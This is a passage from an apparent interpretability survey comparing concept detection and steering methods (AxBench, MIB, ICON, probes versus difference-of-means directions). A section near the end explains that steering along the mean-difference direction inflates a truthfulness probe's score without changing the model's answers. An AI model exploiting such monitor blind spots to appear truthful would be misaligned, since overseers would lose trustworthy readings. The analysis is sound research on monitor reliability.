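The detection scores are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so a method could score well on these texts by picking up vocabulary. The low score for dictionary features is also partly due to their descriptions, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark tests whether a feature matches its automatic label, so it can't distinguish a bad feature from a bad label.

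Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this point in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched dictionary features with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features chosen this way steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. The procedure also filtered features by their effect on the output, but skipping this step made little difference. In this case, features that detected a topic well were also good at steering towards it. But the topics may have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too.

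Other comparisons disagree on whether methods that detect a concept well also steer well. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested methods on ten AxBench concepts and ranked them in the same order for steering as for detection. *PoolBench* (2026) compares ways of combining the activations of a text's tokens. The methods ranked second and third for detection had almost no steering effect or a negative one, although steering effects were small throughout. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), two ways of training Gemma to express AxBench concepts steered well, scoring 0.867 and 0.914 under the study's own protocol, but scored only 0.571 and 0.686 as detectors.

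*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on the causal definition, produces yet another ranking of methods. It supplies pairs of inputs, such as a multiple-choice question and the same question with its answers reordered. Each method has to find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, and interchange interventions then test the part it selects. Distributed alignment search, which is trained on such interventions, performed best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

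This is a fair result under the causal definition, but the user has to know the variable in advance and write the pairs. Sparse autoencoders need neither, which is much of their appeal. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions later did substantially better on this benchmark. But a more flexible method, like a more flexible probe, can more easily construct a variable that the network doesn't compute as a unit.

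### When the true answer is known

The methods in these benchmarks arguably had different purposes. *ICON decomposition* describes a case where the purpose was the same and the right answer was known. It trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without the outline of a microscope lens, then audited the classifier with images in which this artefact often accompanied melanoma. The classifier couldn't have learned to rely on the artefact, so the artefact's importance should have been close to zero.

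When the correlation between the artefact and melanoma was raised from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. The artefact's scores from concept activation vectors stayed high but drifted. ICON, which divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the diagnosis at once, gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers.

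The classifier's early layers encoded the artefact, so an auditor could correctly have reported that it was readable there. But a report that the classifier relied on the artefact would have been false under any definition of a concept.

### Letting the purpose choose

A pluralist would say that researchers don't have to settle on one definition, because they should choose whichever suits the purpose of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends partly on what people want to do with it. Someone who wants to make crude interventions may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee a model's performance.

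What people can find out about a network also depends on what they can do with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. In the bar-code network, someone can find the stripe region by reading activations, but has to change them to discover that the score ignores the sum.

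Pluralism has some support in practice. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of extracting concepts from the same retinal photographs. Concepts from an image-segmentation model were better at locating the relevant areas, while those from a vision-language model were more faithful for blood vessels, so it would be odd to insist that either is better overall.

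Pluralism is harder to apply when one person has two purposes. Suppose a company wants to monitor whether a model is being truthful and also to make it more truthful. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether one direction can do both jobs. They used a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. With a small λ, the direction avoids anything that varies a lot within the groups. With a very large λ, it is simply Δμ.

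In the layer described earlier, stripes move the activation by (1, 1) and brightness moves it by (0, 1). If brightness has a variance of 3 and nothing else varies within the groups, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, 0.25), which largely ignores brightness. With λ = 100, the direction is about (1, 0.97), which is close to the shift that stripes cause.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and review sentiment in three language models, using strengths that disturbed each model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. In the main tests, the best probes had an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of Δμ's steering effect.

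The conflict is more serious for some concepts than for others. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ. For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer, a probe direction did about as well as Δμ in two of the three models. All three concepts involved single directions, so the results don't show what would happen with regions or larger subspaces.

A pluralist can tell the company to use two vectors, one for each job. This is good advice, but the company also has to check the model's answers to know whether the steering worked, because the monitor can't be relied on for that. Adding Δμ to an activation raises the score of every probe in this family, because w · Δμ is positive. In the stripe example, each added unit of (1, 1) raises the score of the probe (1, 0.25) by 1.25. The truthfulness monitor would therefore show an improvement at that layer even if the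 model's answers stayed the same.

Under that check, truthfulness is a property of what the model writes, and both vectors are tools for monitoring or steering it. Using a different vector for each job then works well, but the company still needs a single definition of "truthfulness" to judge either one. If each vector defined its own concept, the company would have no common standard for deciding whether the monitor or the steering had failed.

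The same difficulty arises in deciding whether two models share a concept. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes achieved 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred Δμ had 44–93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own Δμ, and did worse than the transferred probe in 11 of 12 cases. Directions seem to transfer better for reading a concept than for changing it, although imperfect maps may explain part of the gap. Whether two models have the same concept of truthfulness therefore depends on what the concept will be used for.

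Even a stated purpose doesn't always determine which concepts an explanation will identify. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible explanations of a network's behaviour can pass the same strict causal tests. They may attribute different algorithms to the network, or place the same algorithm in different subspaces. The paper suggests that stating the goal can settle some disputes, such as whether an intervention is misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally dormant. Activating such a pathway matters more to someone who wants to know how the network normally works than to someone who only wants to control it. But two teams that both want to know how the network works and agree on the tests could still find different concepts.
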